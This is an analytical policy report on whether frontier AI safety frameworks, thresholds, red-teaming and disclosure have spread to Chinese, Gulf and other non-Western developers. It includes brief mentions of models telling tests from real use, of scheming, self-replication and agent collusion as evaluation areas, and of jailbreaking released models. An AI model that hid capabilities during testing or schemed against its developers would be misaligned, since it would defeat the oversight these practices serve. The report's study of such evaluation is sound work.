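# Do frontier AI safety practices spread to developers in China, the Gulf and other non-Western states?

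## What are frontier AI safety practices, and how could they spread?

Frontier AI safety practices are the procedures that developers of the most capable AI models use to assess whether a model could cause large-scale harm, and to decide what to do if it could. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability at the time. The severe risks these practices address are help with biological weapons, major cyberattacks, and loss of control, where people can no longer correct or stop an AI system.

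Companies and research groups in the United States and Britain worked out most of these practices from 2023 on. Developers in China, the Gulf, South Korea, Japan, India and Russia also build general-purpose models, and whether they test and restrain them in the same way matters to everyone else. An early statement of the idea, METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), addressed the worry that careful developers would slow down while careless ones did not. METR, then a research group named ARC Evals, suggested that a company could keep building more powerful models if its rivals had made the danger unacceptable anyway, provided it told its staff, its board and the government that its work was no longer safe.

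Content safety is different from frontier AI safety, though both are often called "safety". It means preventing outputs that are illegal or forbidden, which in China includes political content. A developer can have strict content controls without ever checking whether its model could help someone culture a pathogen.

### The practices

A safety framework is a developer's published rules for testing its models for severe risk and for responding when a test shows danger. The safeguards it requires depend on what a model can do. METR gives the example of a model that could guide a person with little expertise through building a bioweapon. Its developer would have to make sure that users cannot get that help and that nobody can steal the model's weights, the numerical parameters needed to run a copy. If the developer cannot block the misuse, it should not deploy the model, even inside the company.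 If it cannot protect the weights, it should secure them as well as it can and build no further models with that ability until its security is adequate.

These duties begin at a capability threshold, a stated level of dangerous ability at which the framework requires stronger protection. Anthropic's first framework described one threshold in words, as a model that substantially raises the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks. Another was numerical, a 50 percent success rate on tasks that test whether a model could copy itself and gather resources without human help. Most developers prefer verbal thresholds, which leave them to judge for themselves when a model has crossed one.

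Developers run dangerous-capability evaluations to test whether a model can do something that could cause severe harm. In an uplift trial, for instance, novices plan a piece of laboratory work, some with the model's help and some without, and the testers compare the results. Evaluations can underestimate a model's ability, because a model that performs poorly with a basic prompt may do much better with good tools and instructions. The more rigorous frameworks therefore include a commitment to draw out the model's full ability during testing.

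Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a model behave harmfully in order to find its weaknesses. A tester might pose as a novelist who needs a realistic poisoning scene and see how much chemistry the model provides. A developer can commit merely to carry out red-teaming, or make the stronger commitment not to deploy a model that fails it. Anthropic drew this distinction in its 2023 policy, and committed not to deploy its next class of model if expert red-teamers could get help from it in causing a catastrophe.

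Developers publish the results in a system card, a document released with a model that describes its tests, risks and safeguards. A card might report that the model answered 40 percent of a set of virology questions correctly and that a filter now blocks such questions. Because the developer writes the card, third-party evaluation, which is testing by another organisation, is more credible. For example, a government institute might get the model two weeks before launch and run its own hacking tests.

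Finally, in a staged release, the developer expands access in steps, and tests the model or adds safeguards between them. It might start with a few hundred vetted security researchers, then add paying customers, then open the model to everyone. Developers that publish open weights (parameters that anyone can download, run and modify) can still hold a model back before publication, but they cannot recall it afterwards.

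None of these tests is fully reliable, and they may be getting less reliable. The *International AI Safety Report* by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warns that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, so a dangerous ability could go undetected before release.

### From one company's policy to Seoul

Anthropic published the first framework on 19 September 2023. In the announcement, Anthropic (2023) credited the approach to ARC Evals, which published its own account a week later. Anthropic sorted models into "AI Safety Levels", loosely modelled on the US government's biosafety levels for laboratories, and committed to pausing training or delaying release whenever its safety measures were inadequate for a model's capabilities. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, version 1.0 (2023), describes a catastrophe as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.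 The company hoped other developers would follow in a "race to the top", and wrote in *Responsible Capability Scaling*, its reply to a British government request, that it would like all frontier developers to adopt such policies.

Britain's technology secretary made that request before the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Google DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta responded on 27 October, according to the UK Government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*. A later statement to the UK Parliament adds Inflection. The same day, the UK Government published a list of nine practices, *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), and stressed that none was mandatory.

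OpenAI followed on 18 December with its Preparedness Framework (Axios, *OpenAI touts 'scientific approach' to measure catastrophic risk*, 2023). Its staff would score each kind of risk as low, medium, high or critical, before and after adding safeguards. Under the beta version, OpenAI could deploy a model only if its score with safeguards was medium or lower, and could develop it further only if that score was high or lower. Google DeepMind introduced its framework on 17 May 2024 (Dragan, King and Dafoe, *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework*, 2024). It had critical levels for autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine-learning research (Semafor, *Google DeepMind launches new framework to assess the dangers of AI models*).

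Four days later, Britain and South Korea opened the AI Seoul Summit, where 16 companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Only those three companies had detailed frameworks at the time, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024). By signing, the other 13 promised to write one.

The full text survives in an online archive of AI policy documents, as AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The signatories promised to publish a safety framework for severe risks before the next summit, in France in early 2025. They also undertook to:

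- assess the risks of their frontier models throughout a model's life, including before release;
- set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless they reduced it, with input from trusted parties such as their home governments;
- explain how they will keep risks below those thresholds, including by securing unreleased weights;
- lay down what they will do when a model reaches a threshold and, in the extreme, neither develop nor deploy it;
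- keep investing in their ability to do all this;
- assign roles, responsibilities and sufficient resources inside the company;
- report publicly on how they carry out the commitments, and share more detail with trusted parties such as their home governments;
- explain how, if at all, outsiders take part in assessing the risks and the framework.

They also affirmed some existing good practices, such as internal and external red-teaming and public reporting of what a model can and cannot do. Of the practices described above, only staged release does not appear.

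The commitments are voluntary, and there is no penalty for breaking them. A signatory may withhold commercially sensitive information, and the words "if at all" mean that a company with no outside evaluation can comply by explaining that it has none. The commitments also cover only frontier AI, defined as models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". A developer some way behind the leaders could reasonably argue from the text that it has not yet built such a model, and most developers outside the United States could easily make that argument.

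Five of the 16 signatories listed in the UK Government's press release, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, are from outside the West. G42, a technology group that has since published a framework, and the Technology Innovation Institute, a research centre, are from Abu Dhabi in the United Arab Emirates (UAE). Naver, an internet company, and Samsung Electronics are South Korean. Zhipu, which now calls itself Z.ai, is Chinese. Two more Chinese developers, MiniMax and 01.AI, joined on 7 February 2025 along with the American companies Nvidia and Magic, according to MLex (2025), which cited an update to the UK Government's official page, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Seven of the 20 signatories are now non-Western. None of the 20 is from Japan, India or Russia. Chinese companies also have a separate set of industry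 commitments at home.

Najwa Aaraj, chief executive of the Technology Innovation Institute, reaffirmed in her statement at the signing that the institute would open-source its language models. The Seoul text allows this, but a promise never to deploy a model above a threshold is more demanding for a developer that publishes weights, because it can't recall them if it later finds that the model exceeds the threshold.

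### Four routes

Social scientists have long studied how policies spread from one place to another, a process they call diffusion. In *The International Diffusion of Liberalism*, Simmons, Dobbin and Garrett (2006) asked why privatisation, open capital markets and democracy spread through much of the world in the late twentieth century. They defined diffusion as a process in which other countries' earlier choices systematically influence a government's decision, and they distinguished four mechanisms. In coercion, a powerful country changes a weaker one's incentives. In competition, governments match their rivals' policies for fear of losing investment or trade. In learning, they draw conclusions from what happened elsewhere. In emulation, they follow leaders or peers without much evidence that the policy works.

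The founding work on organisations is older. In *The iron cage revisited* (2000, first published in 1983), DiMaggio and Powell asked why organisations in the same field become so alike. They pointed to coercive pressure from those an organisation depends on, imitation, and shared professional norms. Most AI developers are companies, but governments back several of them, so both literatures apply. Together they suggest four routes by which a safety practice could spread.

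Emulation is copying a practice because respected or leading peers follow it. DiMaggio and Powell linked imitation to unclear goals and uncertain technology, both of which are common in AI safety. If a developer is emulating a leader, one would expect it to adopt the practice soon after the leader does, without a customer or regulator asking for it, and to use the leader's terms in its documents. Western companies show signs of this. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, for example, links to the policies of Anthropic and OpenAI, to METR and to the British government's menu. Because frameworks keep changing, wording can also help show when a developer borrowed from one. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy between September 2023 and 2026, and Google DeepMind (2025) added a new class of capability level to its own framework in April 2026.

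A developer follows the market-access route when it adopts a practice to obtain customers, chips, capital or permission to sell. The best evidence is a written condition in a contract, investment agreement, export licence or procurement rule, with adoption close to the date of the deal. Further evidence would be a developer testing only the version it sells abroad and not the domestic one. Some cases are closer to coercion than to competition, as when a government that controls scarce chips sets terms for their export. A condition also does not prove that the developer was reluctant. Simmons and colleagues cite research suggesting that governments often take loans from the International Monetary Fund because they want the conditions attached. Similarly, a safety team that has been asking for a testing budget may welcome a customer that requires tests.

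Scientific exchange covers papers, meetings, advisers and the movement of researchers, and is the closest of the four to learning. Its signs would be shared test sets and methods, joint authorship, and evaluations that appear in research papers before the company has any policy on them. The panel that advised on the *International AI Safety Report* had nominees from China, India, Japan, South Korea, Saudi Arabia and the UAE, and reviewers at G42, Naver and LG AI Research read a draft, but such contact alone doesn't show that a developer changed what it does. Older research also gives some reason to doubt this channel. In the concluding chapter of a later book on the same question, Garrett, Dobbin and Simmons found strong support for competition and emulation but less for learning, because learning in its textbook form requires more information than governments have.

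State mandate means that the developer's own government requires the practice or presses for it. The obvious evidence is a legal duty, especially if every developer it covers, including those with no business abroad, changes course at about the date it takes effect. That would explain why developers adopted the practice, but not show that it had spread from abroad. To show that, one would have to look for foreign models in the government's drafts and consultations. Western practice has also been moving toward state mandates. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) cites California's Senate Bill 53, which requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and comply with it, and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Such rules are state mandates for developers at home and can be conditions of market access for developers in Beijing or Abu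 Dhabi.

### The same practice without any spreading

Two developers can also arrive at the same rule independently. Gilardi's review *Transnational diffusion* reports a consensus that diffusion results from interdependence, so similar decisions made independently don't count as diffusion. Simmons and colleagues treat independence as the null hypothesis, which must be ruled out before accepting any other explanation. They also describe common shocks, such as a change in world prices, that every government has to respond to at about the same time.

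In AI, the common shock is the growth in model capabilities. Once language models can give useful advice about pathogens, any developer has a reason to test for that ability, even if it knows nothing about Anthropic's practices. If capability alone explains the testing, a developer should start when its own models become dangerous, and its safety documents should look independently written. If the practice has spread from other developers, the timing should instead follow events elsewhere.

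The most useful clues to whether a practice has spread are shared details that could easily have been different. If two companies use the same odd term or arbitrary cut-off, that suggests a common source, though not necessarily that one copied the other. A shared concern about bioweapons is almost no evidence of either. Microsoft's framework uses the same four grades, from low to critical, that OpenAI used in 2023. But software-security teams were already rating flaws with those four words, and both companies employ many people who had used them, so the grades may have come from there.

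### Four levels of adoption

Developers can adopt a safety practice to different degrees. A developer may have promised to follow the practice, published a framework, carried out the practice, or let outsiders check it.

In May, the chief executive of Orrery, a hypothetical developer, signs a public statement that the company will test its models for severe risk. The signature is enough to show that Orrery has made a promise. The following February, Orrery publishes a framework with a threshold. If novices do at least twice as well on a virology planning exercise with the model as without it, the company will keep the weights closed and block such requests. Outsiders can now read and criticise the framework, but nobody has tested anything yet. In June, Orrery runs the exercise on its new model with 60 novices and finds that they do 1.4 times as well with it. It publishes the method and result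 in its system card and plans to release the weights. As far as anyone can tell from its own account, Orrery has carried out the practice. A university laboratory then gets access, repeats the exercise with better prompts and finds that novices do 2.1 times as well. Orrery must now keep the weights closed or break its own rule. If it had released them in June, the finding would have come too late to keep them closed.

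The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, uses a similar scale. Its *Indicator Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2025) grades companies on whether they have signed the commitments, published a framework, or "substantially implemented" it. The last grade is based on a company's answers to a survey, so in the terms used here it is a practice that the developer reports having carried out but no outsider has checked.

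Developers do not have to reach these levels in order. A company might run dangerous-capability evaluations for years without signing or publishing anything, so a count of frameworks would miss it.

### Rules on paper

John Meyer and Brian Rowan's 1977 article *Institutionalized Organizations* gives the classic explanation of why organisations publish rules and then don't follow them. They argued that organisations adopt the formal structures that the people and institutions around them regard as proper, because this brings legitimacy and resources whether or not the structures help with the work. When a rule conflicts with the work, organisations keep the two separate, which sociologists call decoupling. An AI company might publish thresholds to please the hosts of a summit while its product team keeps releasing models on the old schedule. This need not be bad faith, since the company may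 have nobody who knows how to run a biology evaluation.

Decoupling, in which a developer publishes a safety framework but doesn't follow it, is most likely when the audience looks only at the document. A customer who asks for test results is more likely to get the developer to run tests than one who asks only for a framework.

Western developers also fall short on safety practices. Four of them agreed around the Bletchley summit to open their models to testing before release, but by late April 2024 three had yet to give Britain's AI Safety Institute that access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which rated 12 developers' frameworks, found commitments so vague that it is hard to determine whether a company has kept them. A developer that combined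 the best practices of all its peers would score 54 percent, three times the median of about 18 percent. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that five American and British developers had fuller documents, but that these still had "weak teeth" and sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or clear decision-making authority. A developer in Beijing or Abu Dhabi should therefore be compared with what Western developers actually do, since nearly every developer falls short of an ideal framework.

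### Non-Western is not the same as authoritarian

The term "non-Western" covers both democracies, such as South Korea, Japan and India, and non-democracies, such as China, Russia and the UAE. At the Seoul summit, neither geography nor regime type predicted who would sign. The leaders' statement, reproduced in the Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), lists Japan, South Korea and Singapore with the United States, Canada, Australia and European governments, but not India, China or the UAE. Yet Chinese and Emirati companies signed the developers' commitments, and no Japanese company did.

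Regime type probably matters most for evidence of state mandates and evidence from outside checks. A government that can instruct a company by telephone may not create a legal duty that researchers can find, so state mandates will be harder to see in China or the Gulf than in South Korea. Outsiders will also check fewer developers' practices where courts, journalists and laboratories have less freedom to contradict a large company or the state behind it, whatever the developers intend.

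South Korea is both a democracy and a US military ally, so if Korean developers behave more like American ones than Chinese developers do, either fact could be the reason. The UAE, a federation of monarchies with close ties to Washington, and India, a democracy with no such alliance, are more informative cases because the two explanations predict different behavior there.

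## What have Chinese developers promised?

On 24 December 2024, seven months after the Seoul summit, 17 Chinese companies signed their own safety commitments. The China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024) lists the signatories, which include most of the country's leading developers. The 17 are large technology and telecoms groups (Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent, Huawei, Ant Group, China Mobile, an AI subsidiary of China Telecom, and ByteDance's cloud company, Volcano Engine), newer model builders (DeepSeek, Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI) and older AI and software firms (SenseTime, Megvii, iFlytek, Fourth Paradigm and 360). Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, did not sign at that point.

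The alliance is an industry body with close ties to the state. Its secretariat is the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. CAICT drafted the commitments, and its president is the alliance's secretary general.

### Six clauses and a revision

The signatories promised to:

- put a named leader and a specialist team in charge of AI safety, set "realistic" risk baselines, and manage risk throughout development and deployment, with appropriate measures for open-source releases;
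- have red-teaming specialists test models before each release or update;
- protect training data from tampering, and encrypt business data and control access to it;
- monitor the hardware and software their systems run on, with regular penetration tests and a plan for incidents;
- disclose their safety measures, and tell the public what a model can do, where it applies, and what its limits and risks are;
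- research the risks of frontier applications, including "uncontrollable elements" in AI agents and robots, and publish what they find.

The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, which helps explain why encryption and penetration tests appear next to red-teaming. A company can therefore do a great deal of *anquan* work without addressing severe risk.

Nobody enforces the commitments. Even so, *AI Safety in China #19* (2025), a newsletter from the Beijing AI safety organisation Concordia AI, called them the strongest collective position Chinese industry had taken on AI safety, and described CAICT's follow-up as a sign of serious intent. CAICT asked the signatories to send details by 15 March 2025, including how they had organised their safety teams and which datasets they used for safety evaluations. It also encouraged them to share their risk evaluation methods, and referred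 them to OpenAI's and Anthropic's frameworks.

According to CAICT's *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), a research report on AI safety governance, 18 companies disclosed 43 practices in July 2025, covering areas such as team structures, risk baselines, red-teaming methods and emergency response. By the time of the report, in January 2026, the number of signatories had grown to 22. But the companies wrote these disclosures themselves, and CAICT describes testing to verify them as something the industry could do in future.

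On 26 July 2025, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, CAICT and several research institutions released a revised text, CnAISDA's *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework* (2025). CnAISDA, the China AI Safety and Development Association, is a network of universities, state-backed laboratories and think tanks that presents itself as China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes. Despite its title, the document is a set of shared promises, not a developer's safety framework.

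Five of the six original clauses are nearly unchanged. A new seventh clause commits signatories to international cooperation, public education and helping to close the gap between countries with and without AI. Under the rewritten sixth clause, on frontier research, signatories would now assess how people might abuse AI in frontier fields and prevent its abuse in high-risk scenarios. This is closer to Western concerns about misuse, although the text doesn't mention biological weapons or cyberattacks. The rewritten clause also omits "uncontrollable elements", the 2024 version's closest reference to loss of control.

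It is unclear which companies back the July revision. Elmgren, Singer and Guest (2025), in *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, reported that DeepSeek was missing from it. A reader replied beneath the article that no company had signed the revision yet, since it was a plan for future work, and that DeepSeek had just disclosed how it was carrying out the first version. The Future of Life Institute, however, lists DeepSeek as a signatory of the revision. The July announcement names only research institutions as having launched the text, which best fits the reader's account, so DeepSeek's reported absence does not establish that it backed out.

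### Comparison with the Seoul commitments

The two sets of commitments differ most on what a developer must do when a model turns out to be dangerous.

| | Seoul, May 2024 | China, December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | Internal and external, for severe and novel threats | By specialists, before every release or update; no mention of severe threats or outside testers |
| Thresholds | Levels at which a severe risk becomes intolerable, with reasons and examples | "Realistic" baselines that each company sets for itself |
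| Halting development | No development or deployment if the developer cannot keep risk below the threshold | Nothing |
| Security | Unreleased model weights and insider threats | Training data, business data and infrastructure; no mention of weights |
| Transparency | A published framework by February 2025, reports on progress, and an account of any role for outsiders | Safety measures, capabilities, limits and risks; no framework and no deadline |
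| Open-source releases | Nothing specific | "Appropriate" safety measures |

Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, found similar and sometimes identical language in the Seoul and Chinese commitments, and concluded that the Seoul text had directly inspired the Chinese one. Two details support this conclusion. In the text that AGORA archives, the Seoul signatories promise to report their models' capabilities, limitations and domains of appropriate use, and the Chinese signatories promise to report nearly the same three things. Both groups also promise to build AI that helps with the great challenges facing the world or society. Because this isn't a safety measure, a drafter who had never seen the Seoul text would have had little reason to include it.

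Singer, however, overstates how similar the two texts are on red-teaming. He says that both commit developers to exercises to identify severe threats. In the Chinese clause, developers promise to test large models' general understanding, reasoning and decision-making, and their performance in industry, education, healthcare, finance and law. A company could keep that promise by checking whether its medical chatbot gives sound advice, without testing for severe risk.

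The "realistic" baselines are an even weaker substitute for thresholds. The Chinese phrase means baselines that fit actual needs, and the companies decide what those are. CAICT's 2026 report suggests how they might do so. Its advice on setting bottom lines uses the example of Alibaba, which sets out compliance points on personal information, content safety, model safety and intellectual property. CAICT separately advises companies to decide how much frontier risk they will accept, using OpenAI's Preparedness Framework as the example. So CAICT understands what a capability threshold is and recommends something like it, but the commitments it drafted do not require one.

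Without a threshold, nothing would trigger a halt. A signatory whose model did alarmingly well on a virology test would need a process for reducing the risk, but it could still release the model without breaking any promise. Singer suggests that the drafters left out red lines because the government wants AI to drive economic growth and is wary of appearing to over-regulate after its earlier crackdown on technology companies. Red lines may also be missing because a company that has never measured whether its models help with weapons would struggle to say how much help is too much.

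The Chinese commitments are broader in two respects. They cover AI models in general, not only frontier models, and they mention open-source releases, which are important in China because its best-known models have open weights. However, the reference to "appropriate" measures is very vague.

### From pledge to framework: Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI

Zhipu, now Z.ai, was the only Chinese company to sign in Seoul, although the organisers had approached others. Its chief executive, Zhang Peng, contributed a statement to the UK government's announcement. By signing, Zhipu promised to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit of 10 and 11 February 2025. MiniMax and 01.AI made the same promise on 7 February, three days before the summit, so they are unlikely to have expected to meet the deadline.

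In October 2025, Elmgren and colleagues wrote that none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled the Seoul commitments. However, a Future of Life Institute table from about the same time listed Z.ai's framework as published, with implementation in progress. In its *AI Safety Index Report* (2025), from December, the institute credited Z.ai only with saying that it was developing a plan for existential risk, and its summer 2026 index, with evidence up to 3 June, lists the framework as unpublished. The 2026 entry is more credible because its graders examined each company's framework in detail and had no document to grade for Z.ai. They also found none at Alibaba or DeepSeek, but those two companies had never promised one.

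None of the three appeared to have published a framework by the end of October 2026. From June until then, headlines in Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China* covered several safety stories about Chinese companies, including a new safety department at ByteDance and a staged release of Z.ai's GLM-5.3 model, but none announced a company framework. This is weak evidence, since a company could publish a framework on its website without making a headline. But the newsletter follows the subject closely, and a framework from a leading Chinese developer would be a first. MiniMax and 01.AI have no known frameworks either, though they get less scrutiny because the Future of Life Institute doesn't grade them.

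Z.ai has therefore missed its deadline by more than a year and a half, though its leaders may still care about severe risk. In October 2025 Zhang signed an open letter calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely, and strong public support. Of the nine companies in the 2026 index, Z.ai was the only one whose chief executive had signed. But the letter didn't give outsiders specific promises to hold Z.ai to, which a framework would.

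The French company Mistral signed in Seoul on the same day as Zhipu and had also published no framework by June 2026, so the failure is not unique to China.

### The Shanghai framework

The nearest Chinese equivalent to a Western safety framework comes from outside the commercial companies. In July 2025, at the time of the Shanghai conference, Concordia AI and Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, published version 1.0 of the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework. Shanghai AI Laboratory's companion report, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), describes the framework's method and applies it to 18 models.

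The framework breaks each risk into three parts: the capability that makes the harm possible, the source of the threat, and the environment in which a developer deploys the model. For example, the capability might be finding mistakes in a laboratory protocol for growing a virus, and the threat source might be a small group that wants to start an outbreak but keeps failing in the laboratory. The environment might be a monitored online service, where the developer can spot suspicious requests and close accounts, or a downloaded copy from which the group has stripped the safeguards. A test score alone wouldn't show that the developer can intervene only in the first environment, because the model's capability is the same in both.

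This analysis leads to two kinds of threshold. A red line is an outcome judged unacceptable. A yellow line is an early warning, defined by a concrete scenario that could lead to such an outcome. In the virus example, the outbreak would belong to the red line, and a realistic account of how the group gets the missing help from the model would belong to the yellow line.

The lines divide models into three zones, each with its own consequences:

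- In the green zone, a developer can deploy the model routinely and continue to monitor it.
- In the yellow zone, it has to strengthen its safeguards and control the deployment.
- In the red zone, it has to suspend development, deployment or both until it has reduced the risk sufficiently.

The red zone sets a point at which a developer has to stop, which the industry commitments lack. Western frameworks have a similar structure. OpenAI's current framework calls for stronger safeguards when a model reaches "High" capability and a halt to development at "Critical", and Google DeepMind sets alert thresholds a little below its critical levels.

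The companion report covers seven areas:

- cyber offence;
- biological and chemical risks;
- persuasion and manipulation;
- strategic deception and scheming, in which a model hides its aims or abilities from its developers;
- uncontrolled AI research and development;
- self-replication;
- collusion between AI agents.

This list is much more specific than anything in the industry commitments, and several of its items concern loss of control. The boundaries are preliminary, and it can be difficult to tell which zone a model is in. For biological and chemical risks, testing could not rule out that most of the models tested were already in the yellow zone.

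No commercial developer, in China or elsewhere, is known to have adopted the framework. The 2026 index should have recorded any public adoption by Alibaba, DeepSeek or Z.ai, but the Future of Life Institute instead cited the industry commitments when it described what the three companies had agreed to. Shanghai AI Laboratory applied the framework to models from Alibaba and DeepSeek. It did not need the companies' agreement because the models' weights are open, and the results did not oblige the companies to do anything.

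### Convergence or reputation management?

Singer thinks Chinese and Western companies are converging on the same safety practices. He says China tends to adopt an international idea by first launching a domestic version, so that the idea has Chinese roots. For instance, the government announced its Global AI Governance Initiative two weeks before it signed the Bletchley Declaration in November 2023. If he is right, the December commitments were a step toward the Seoul commitments, and we should expect more Chinese companies to sign them, later versions of the domestic text to move toward thresholds, and companies to publish their own frameworks.

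The commitments may instead serve mainly to make Chinese AI look responsible, above all to foreigners. The preamble to the December text describes self-discipline as "key to earning the trust of the global community". More tellingly, the Chinese version of the July revision refers to winning the trust of society, while the English version refers to the trust of the international community. CAICT noted in its announcement that foreign experts at the conference had highly praised the companies' commitments. If reputation is the main purpose, one would expect new texts around international events, changes to the clauses that foreigners care about, and flattering disclosures that nobody verifies, but not a threshold that could delay a product.

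So far the record fits reputation management somewhat better. The December text came seven weeks before the Paris summit, and the revision was released at China's main international AI conference. The revision added cooperation and left out thresholds. No other Chinese company had joined the Seoul commitments after MiniMax and 01.AI by September 2025, when CAICT still counted 20 signatories in all. But CAICT also asked companies for their evaluation datasets and referred them to OpenAI's and Anthropic's frameworks, which it would have had little need to do if it only wanted good publicity. It seems to have wanted companies to adopt the practices too. The Shanghai framework also shows that some Chinese researchers are willing to write down a point at which development should stop.

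According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause unilaterally if a model approached a red line. In December 2024, a text with no halting clause fell well short of Western promises. The gap is smaller now, although Chinese developers have done nothing to close it.

A promise made for appearances may also become a legal duty later. Singer notes that in 2019 and 2020, working groups of the same alliance, led by CAICT officials, produced recommendations and a self-discipline pledge that became the basis for China's rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. If the December commitments also become the basis for regulation, developers will have to comply whatever their reasons for signing. But a regulation that copied the present text would still let each company set its own baselines, and would not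 require any of them to stop.

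## What do Chinese developers test and disclose?

The companies that signed China's industry commitments in December 2024 promised to have specialists test every model before release, and to tell the public about its limits and risks. In October 2026 SemiAnalysis, a Californian research firm, reported how much of this testing outsiders can see. Its researchers reviewed 857 models released between 2021 and 15 September 2026 by nine Chinese developers: Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax and StepFun. All except Moonshot and StepFun were original signatories, ByteDance through its cloud company.

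SemiAnalysis found published safety results that it could match to the specific model for 31 of the 857 releases (3.6 percent), according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). Nine releases (1.1 percent) had such a result at or before launch. The researchers found no safety disclosure at all for 813.

The remaining 13 releases fit neither description, so they presumably came with some safety information but no result that anyone could tie to the model. For instance, a company might write that it had red-teamed a whole family of models without giving a score for any of them. Much of what Chinese companies disclosed through CAICT in 2025 was equally general and would not help anyone decide whether a particular model is safe to download.

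### How much depends on the denominator

The 3.6 percent figure weights every release equally, so a company that publishes many small variants will look more secretive than one that publishes a single large model. In April 2025, for example, Alibaba released eight Qwen3 models on one day, ranging from 0.6 billion to 235 billion parameters. The smallest does not need a bioweapons evaluation. If Alibaba had tested only the largest and published the result, a count of releases could still have counted only one of the eight as having a published result.

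Counting only flagships could change the result a lot. Suppose, generously, that each of the nine companies released ten flagship models in the period, and that each of the 31 published results was for a different one. Then 34 percent of the 90 flagships would have a result, almost ten times the headline figure of 3.6 percent. Nobody should therefore quote 3.6 percent as the share of dangerous Chinese models that their developers have tested.

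The figure for results at launch is much more reliable. On the same assumptions, it would be nine out of 90, or 10 percent. It would reach half only if the nine companies had released just 18 flagships in more than five and a half years, an average of two each. DeepSeek released at least three (V3, R1 and V4). However one counts, Chinese developers rarely published a safety result by the time a model came out.

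Of the 31 results, 22 appeared only after launch, too late to affect the release of a model with open weights.

DeepSeek, for example, published the weights of its R1 model in January 2025 and a detailed safety report in September, in the supplement to a paper in *Nature*. DeepSeek rated the model's safety without filters as moderate, about level with OpenAI's GPT-4o, and better with the filters on DeepSeek's own service. By September, people had been downloading R1 without those filters for eight months. DeepSeek also warned that users could jailbreak R1 into producing dangerous content, and that further training could weaken the protections of a public model.

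Starting the count in 2021 also lowers the percentage, because it includes models released before developers had much of a practice to copy. A fair comparison with the West would need to use the same method and include every small variant of Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama in the denominator.

"Safety-evaluation result" is also a broad category. It includes scores for refusing abusive requests, which show little about whether a model could help someone plan a cyberattack, so the number of releases with a published test for severe risk may be well below 31. However, the companies may have tested many models privately, as the China Economic Review notes. At least some testing does happen out of public view. CAICT has tested models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu but mostly kept the models anonymous in its results, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*.

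### The Future of Life Institute's grades

The Future of Life Institute's index covers fewer companies in more depth. Its staff gather evidence on each company, and outside experts then grade the company in several areas, among them risk assessment and safety frameworks. The overall score follows the American grade-point scale, on which 4 is an A, 1 is a D and 0 is an F. In the summer 2026 edition, the five lowest scores that bear on the comparison between Chinese and Western developers were:

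| Company | Home country | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Z.ai | China | 0.88 |
| Alibaba | China | 0.87 |
| xAI | United States | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | China | 0.47 |
| Mistral | France | 0.33 |

All three Chinese companies scored below 1 (a D), but so did xAI and Mistral. Z.ai and Alibaba scored higher than both of them, and DeepSeek scored higher than Mistral. No Chinese company has come near the top of the ranking. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each scored above 2, while the three Chinese companies all scored about 1.

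The three Chinese companies had no safety frameworks for the experts to grade. The clearest evidence on risk assessment comes from the previous edition. In the Future of Life Institute's *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), staff recorded which tests each company had reported for several kinds of severe risk. For biological and chemical risks, the entry for each of the three Chinese companies was "Not Mentioned". xAI had reported results on four sets of questions, which covered knowledge useful for biological and chemical weapons, mistakes in laboratory protocols, and practical problems in virology.

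In 2026, xAI scored lower overall than two companies without a framework, even though it had both a framework and a record of published tests. The overall score evidently depends on much besides the practices at issue here. In explaining Z.ai's grade, for example, the Future of Life Institute credited the company with being more transparent than its Chinese peers, building some safety research into its products, and having some meaningful arrangements for responding to incidents. These merits don't show whether Z.ai tests its models for severe risk, and the risk-assessment evidence is a better guide to that than the overall score.

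The index and the SemiAnalysis count are also not independent confirmations of the same finding, because both depend heavily on what companies choose to publish. If Alibaba ran excellent biology tests but didn't publish the results, it would do badly on both.

### Is this a Western lens?

People in the Chinese industry reply that outsiders should not judge it by Western standards. The institute conceded part of this argument in its summer 2025 edition, noting that self-governance and information-sharing are less prominent in Chinese corporate culture, and that Chinese developers rely less on voluntary rules because the state already regulates them. American companies publish frameworks partly because, until recently, the government required nothing of them. A Chinese company that reports to a regulator may see no reason to inform the public too.

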